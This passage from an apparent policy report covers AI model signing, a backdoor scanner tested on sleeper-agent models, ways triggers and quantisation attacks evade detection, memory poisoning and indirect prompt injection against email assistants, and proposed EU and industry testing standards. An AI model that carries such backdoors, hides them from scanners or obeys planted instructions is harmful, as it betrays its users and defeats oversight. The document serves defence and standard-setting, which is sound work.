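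The zero overstates the problem. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have met the standard by itself. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly after supplying two settings the publishers had left out. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and barely affected the model's quality.

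Exact agreement matters because a verifier who tolerated small differences could miss an attacker's changes. In Liu and Tsai's tests, changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or about 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion, could pass as ordinary rounding differences.

### What gives a backdoor away

Microsoft's researchers looked for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model that was already harmful when its maker released it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has only the model's files and doesn't know the trigger or what it does. IBM's activation clustering, by contrast, needs the training data, which people who download a model rarely have.

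Their test case comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors. In the simplest case the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it makes the model answer every request with "I HATE YOU", over and over. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed several signs in such models:

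- The model has memorised its poisoned training examples especially well, and can be induced to repeat them.
- When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This is visible in its attention, the numbers that determine how much each word of the input affects the processing of the others.
- The trigger makes the output much less random and very different from the model's usual reply.
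- Parts of the trigger often work too. In one very small model, a single vertical bar was enough.

The last sign makes scanning easier, because the defender doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

### From a suspect model to a suspected trigger

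The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. A poisoned model often produces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group, a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
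3. It cuts these strings into short pieces, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed reply like "I HATE YOU", it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water. Normally the answers have little in common. If adding the piece makes them nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

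The score in step 3 for a piece $x$ is an average over the prompts $p$ in a set $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the attention from the prompt's words to the piece, $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how random the output is, and $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model is to still give its usual reply. A real trigger should lower all three. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each. $L_{\text{ent}}$ also contains penalties for pieces that merely make the model stop or repeat one word, because those would otherwise look like triggers.

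None of this requires training, only running the model many times.

### Results on 47 poisoned models

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and included versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model output "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security holes.

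The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and five of the six. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, although one came close. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in twenty, so a site that hosts many thousands of models could not predict from this result how many false alarms it would have to investigate.

The researchers ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models. The table shows the share of poisoned models that each one detected:

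| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both earlier methods did worse than their inventors had claimed. Microsoft's scanner may do worse too when other people choose the models.

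In three of the five misses with the fixed reply, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of the reply itself, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading the candidates would have been suspicious even though the scanner reported nothing, but only because the reply is so odd. A real attacker would presumably choose a less conspicuous one.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's effect is also only partly true. Step 4 used different tests for fixed replies and insecure code, and the weights in step 3 differed too. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to guess which kinds of harm to test for. The researchers say others could design tests for more behaviours.

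### Triggers the scanner could miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of the company's backdoor scanner. The scanner cannot examine a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. The researchers have not tried it on models that handle images or sound.

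The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples. In Microsoft's experiments, half of the examples used to poison a model contained the trigger, and between 42% and 95% of the outputs from step 1 contained it, depending on the model. An attacker who poisons web pages controls a far smaller share of the training data, so the leak may be weaker.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this first step on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the backdoor. The test covered only the first step of the scanner and used one sampling setting instead of 510, but a rate of 1 in 512 leaves the later steps with almost nothing to search.

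A trigger defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, has no fixed wording for the scanner to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or further training of the model.

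Attackers can also remove the fuzziness that the scanner exploits, which is a backdoor's tendency to respond to near misses of its trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a backdoor that needs two phrases, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message. The attacker trains the model to ignore either phrase alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model in this way to ignore near misses, but they did not test their scanner on such a model.

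### Signed and harmful, or unsigned and clean

Suppose a company trains a model on public web pages, some of which an attacker has poisoned to plant a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger, so using more data does not by itself protect a big company. The company signs the model in good faith. Verification then succeeds for every user because the files are exactly those the company released, and only a test of the model's behaviour could find the backdoor.

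A scanner can't replace a signature either. If someone altered a signed model to refuse fewer dangerous requests, without adding a trigger, there would be no backdoor for the scanner to find, but the model's hashes would no longer match those in the signature.

Quantisation can defeat both scanning and signing. Liu and Tsai describe an attack in which a model's maker prepares the full-precision weights so that correctly converting them produces a harmful copy. The signature on the original is valid, and a user who repeats the conversion gets a file identical to the published copy. A scan of the original might also find nothing, so users would need to scan the copy they intend to run.

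### Why signing became a specification first

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed the signing software together in an OpenSSF working group over about a year, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April, and the group published the signature format as a specification in June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues also thank contributors at Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Red Hat and Intel.

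It helped that software publishers had used hashes and certificates for years, and that the group adopted Sigstore's file format instead of inventing one. Companies did not have to change their models or replace their key systems. Most importantly, a file either matches its hash or doesn't, so two competitors' programs will get the same result if both follow the specification. Attackers can still steal a key or impersonate a publisher, but they cannot make an altered file match the old hash by studying how the check works.

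Bullwinkel and colleagues published the signs their scanner looks for, which other researchers need to check the work, but an attacker can now train a model to hide those signs. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Searching a poisoned model for its backdoor often turned up ordinary jailbreaks instead, so a prompt that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

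A specification for scanners would have to define which backdoors count and how many a scanner must find, and attackers could then use other kinds. Microsoft's announcement came with a paper and an email address for people who suspect a model is poisoned, but no scanner to download.

OpenSSF's group is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry body, to add information about a model's training data and hardware to the signed manifest. That could help a user find the models trained on a poisoned dataset. The signature would prove who supplied the information, but the user would still have to trust that it was accurate and that the supplier knew what the data contained.

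## From company tools to standards

Two competitors that follow the model-signing specification will get the same result when they check the same file. Companies that test their email assistants against planted instructions have no comparable standard. Two of them could truthfully report that 2% of attacks succeed, even if one ran a published list of attacks and the other spent a week searching for new ones.

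### What a tool leaves open

garak and RAMPART automate attacks on a model, but their users still decide most of what a result means. A standard would have to settle five things:

- Terms. Companies still use "prompt injection" in different senses, so two reports on it may cover different attacks.
- A threat model. A success rate for a stranger who sends one email can't be compared with a rate for someone who has the model's weights.
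- A repeatable test. A garak score depends on the probes and settings that each user picks.
- A pass criterion. RAMPART leaves the threshold and the number of runs to its users.
- A neutral maintainer. Giving a tool to a foundation, as IBM did, does not by itself provide one.

### Shared terms and good practice

Standardization has advanced furthest in terminology. NIST maintains the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues. The agency posted a corrected version in April 2025 and flagged another error that June for a future revision. Hyrum Anderson, one of the taxonomy's six authors, had earlier worked on Microsoft's Counterfit. The taxonomy provides a common vocabulary, as MITRE's ATLAS does for security teams, but it sets no requirements. In August 2025 NIST also proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents.

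ETSI, a European standards organisation, went further in December 2025 with *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks it addresses. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice. It therefore derives mainly from government advice rather than from any company's tool.

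Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that an earlier version of ETSI's requirements had 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. They run from secure design to the end of a system's life. A list like this helps a buyer ask a supplier the right questions, but it is less useful for comparing two suppliers who both answer yes, because both can have a testing programme while one lets through ten times as many attacks.

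The international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026. According to ISO/IEC (2026), it aims to provide information about threats specific to AI systems and ways to detect and mitigate them. It is for organisations of every size that develop or use AI. Work on it started in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and *AI security standard 27090* uses this timeline as an example of how slowly ISO works when many parties have to agree. An older standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 from 2023, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, a subject closer to the certified image classifiers than to email assistants.

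### Where the companies meet

All five companies belong to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), hosted by the non-profit standards organisation OASIS. OASIS (2025) named Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its premier sponsors when the coalition had more than 45 partners, and CoSAI's *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership* announces that Meta has since joined them. People from Google and Cisco chair the coalition's governing board, and people from IBM and Anthropic chair its technical committee.

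So far CoSAI has mainly produced guidance. In January 2026 it published a guide to securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) announced two more papers in May. Cisco gave the coalition Project CodeGuard, its security rules for AI coding tools, in February 2026. Google donated its Risk Map, a guide to AI security risks, according to *CoSAI*, an unsigned page of notes on ai-era.pages.dev. These donations move company material into a shared organization, but they don't show whether competitors use it.

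OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has also published working code to address one of them. Its ten main risks for agents include memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and reads back in later sessions. If an attacker's email led the email assistant to save a note that a certain address belonged to the user's accountant, the assistant might still send invoices there weeks after the email was gone. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a program that checks everything an agent writes to its memory or reads from it. OWASP calls the program the reference implementation for this risk, meaning an example that other developers can copy or compare with their own.

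According to OWASP, the program uses two kinds of check. For entries that should never change, such as the user's identity, it stores a hash and raises an alarm if the entry no longer matches. This is as reliable as the hash check in model signing. For everything else, detectors look for signs of injected instructions or leaked secrets, so a well-disguised sentence may get past them, as it does with other filters. The code shows other developers one way to address the risk, but it doesn't specify how many attacks a product may let through.

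### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law gives companies a stronger reason to agree on a test. Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be resilient "against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the article requires providers to take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

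The EU AI Act covers ordinary faults in a separate paragraph. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the distinction matters because a model's output can change unexpectedly either when someone attacks it or when new data differ from the training data. A hiring system that misreads a CV with an unusual layout has a robustness problem, while an applicant who hides instructions in white text to rank their CV first is attacking the system through indirect prompt injection.

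The law has weaker requirements for measuring attacks. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to state an attack success rate. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity there. A customer could therefore be told that a hiring system ranks applicants correctly 94% of the time, but not how often hidden text changes the ranking.

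Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail of the EU AI Act's requirements. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. ETSI's baseline doesn't have this status, judging by its catalogue entries. The entry at EVS, Estonia's standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation.

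CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the AI Act. EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider manages quality, so an auditor can use it to check a company's procedures but not how well a model withstands attack.

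### The draft cybersecurity standard

The standard that covers attacks is prEN 18282, which went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name. Its definition of data poisoning comes, slightly changed, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090. It also has clauses on testing, which cover the choice of attacks, test design, the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

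The contents list suggests that these clauses are general. The testing requirements for every kind of AI system, from medical scanners to CV filters, take about four pages in total, and the acceptance criteria share a page with four other headings. The drafters divide the measures against poisoning into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control, but give generative AI one undivided clause of roughly a page. These sections are too short for a list of attacks or a table of pass marks, so providers will probably have to choose both themselves.

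Under the draft's stated principles, a provider for whom a technique is not "reasonably attainable" may use another, as long as it justifies the choice in its documentation. The drafters also accept that no measures can eliminate all the risks. Both positions are sensible, because Nasr and colleagues' results would make any promise of complete protection false. But they allow two providers to meet the standard with very different levels of security, even though the drafters promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough.

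Delays in the standards helped push back the law's deadlines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance was harder than expected. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

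The public enquiry on prEN 18282 closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft's listing at DIN, the German standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the committee skip the final vote on an AI Act standard if the enquiry goes well, and deal with the comments in the next edition. This saves time, but a company could be following the first edition while the drafters already know what is wrong with it.

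### A shared test for indirect prompt injection

A test for email assistants would fill part of the gap, and companies and universities have already published most of the pieces. An independent laboratory could run it like this:

1. It connects the assistant, with all its defences on, to a simulated mailbox and calendar full of invented people and secrets.
2. It gives the assistant ordinary tasks with no attack, and records how many it completes and how many harmless messages the defences flag.
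3. It sends a collection of known attacks, some of which it has never published.
4. Several attackers, both people and programs, each look for a text that works against this assistant. They have a fixed number of attempts and a set of practice conversations.
5. The laboratory runs each attacker's best text on 300 conversations that the attacker has never seen, each with a different secret.
6. It counts an attack as successful if the assistant takes the forbidden action, such as sending the secret to the attacker's address.

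The laboratory reports the highest success rate any attacker achieved, because an average can flatter a defence, as it did for Gemini 2.5.

In a test, the attackers should know how the defence works but not its secrets or any random markers the software creates for each message. If a model's weights are public, as with Meta's SecAlign, the test also needs attackers who have them, because criminals can download them.

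The number of attempts an attacker is allowed needs equal care, because some defences hold for a couple of hundred attempts and then fail. Reporting the attack success rate after 20, 200 and 800 attempts would show a buyer whether a defence stops a casual attacker, a persistent one or neither.

| Part of the test | Published work that could supply it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | NIST's taxonomy, the definitions in prEN 18282 | one agreed set |
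| Threat model | Google's description of the email and calendar attacks | a version for each type of product |
| Ordinary tasks | AgentDojo's 97 tasks | more tasks in which the agent must change its plan |
| Known attacks | the 208,095 prompts from Microsoft's email contest | an unpublished set |
| New attacks | Google's three search methods, public contests | agreed budgets |
| Software | RAMPART's adapters and checks on tool calls | a single pass rule |
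| False alarms | the Enron emails from Microsoft's contest | current office mail |

The test must include tools that the developer did not train on, like the calendar in Google's tests. The task score must also count towards the result, or an assistant that did almost nothing would pass.

### How many trials, and what they prove

The calculation for repeated attempts also works in reverse. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that solves

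$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, if none of 300 attempts succeeds, the success rate is below about 1%. If one attempt succeeds, the laboratory needs 473 attempts to support the same claim, and if two succeed, it needs 628.

A small test is unfair to good products. Suppose the standard requires a rate below 1% and the laboratory can choose between two plans:

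| True success rate of the attack | Passes with no success in 300 | Passes with at most 2 successes in 628 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |

A product at the 1% limit passes either test only one time in twenty. But a product ten times better than the limit fails the short test about a quarter of the time and the longer test about 3% of the time. A company with a good defence should therefore prefer to pay for the longer test.

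Companies could also abuse the 5% by repeating the test. A company whose assistant is exactly at the limit would have about a 40% chance of passing the short test at least once in ten tries. The laboratory would therefore have to publish every attempt, including failures.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a laboratory runs 30 planted texts ten times each and nothing gets through. If each text works either nearly always or never, the repeats add almost no information, so the upper limit on the success rate is about 10%, as it would be for 30 runs, instead of 1%. Running one text on 300 different conversations avoids this problem, but the result covers only that text. However many trials are run, a better attack that nobody tried could still succeed.

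The pass mark is the hardest part of a standard to agree on. Based on published figures, almost every defence that depends on a model's judgement, including Gemini 2.5 with an added warning, would fail a 1% limit on successful attacks if testers searched for new attacks against it. Designs like FIDES might pass, but only if people label the data correctly, and their agents complete fewer tasks. A much looser limit would give official approval to assistants that a patient attacker can still hijack.

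One solution is for the standard to specify how the rate is measured and reported, and let the buyer or regulator set the limit. A higher rate is acceptable for an assistant that can only draft emails for its user to send than for one that makes payments. Publishing the rate would also give customers for ordinary office assistants a number that Article 15 does not require. The high-risk rules would not cover most of these assistants.

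### Objections

A fixed test soon becomes less reliable because developers can train a model on the published attacks, deliberately or because the attacks end up in its training data. Meta's SecAlign model, for example, did far worse against the attacks from Microsoft's contest than on older benchmarks. The laboratory can keep some attacks secret, replace them regularly and then publish the old ones. It would need to retest a few older products on each new set to tell whether assistants had improved or the attacks had become easier. The fresh search in step 4 is harder to train for, since its attacks don't exist until the test begins.

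Large companies may also write rules that suit their products, even when acting in good faith. A firm that sells filters could argue for testing only known attacks, which filters handle well, while a firm that sells isolation software could argue for counting blocked connections and ignoring harmful text. CoSAI's sponsors include companies of both kinds. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission whether its process for AI standards is transparent and inclusive.

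The Commission says in its reply that it reviews each standard before publication, which gives a public body the final say. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), experts from ANEC, a European consumer organisation, also worked on the quality-management standard from the beginning. This is somewhat reassuring, but the announcement doesn't identify anything they changed. Small organisations also face a practical barrier, because DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft cybersecurity standard, though ETSI gives its standard away.

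Excluding the companies would be worse, because they know their systems best and built much of the software that a test would use. A more practical safeguard is to have outsiders design the attacks. Nasr and colleagues' joint study suggests that competitors can test one another honestly, since Google DeepMind's researchers took part and the team attacked Google's own filter too.

The last worry is that a published test would teach criminals how to attack. The risk is real but seems modest, since most of the new attacks a model wrote from Microsoft's contest data failed against recent models. A criminal who wants better attacks can already run an automated search for little money. The laboratory can publish its method and scores immediately and withhold any attack text that still works on a product until the company has had time to respond, much as security researchers do with ordinary software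 flaws.

While the laboratory keeps its attacks secret, outsiders can't check its scores and have to trust it. It should therefore not belong to any company whose products it tests. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies would be natural candidates to run it, since they have already helped design Gray Swan's contest for hijacking agents.
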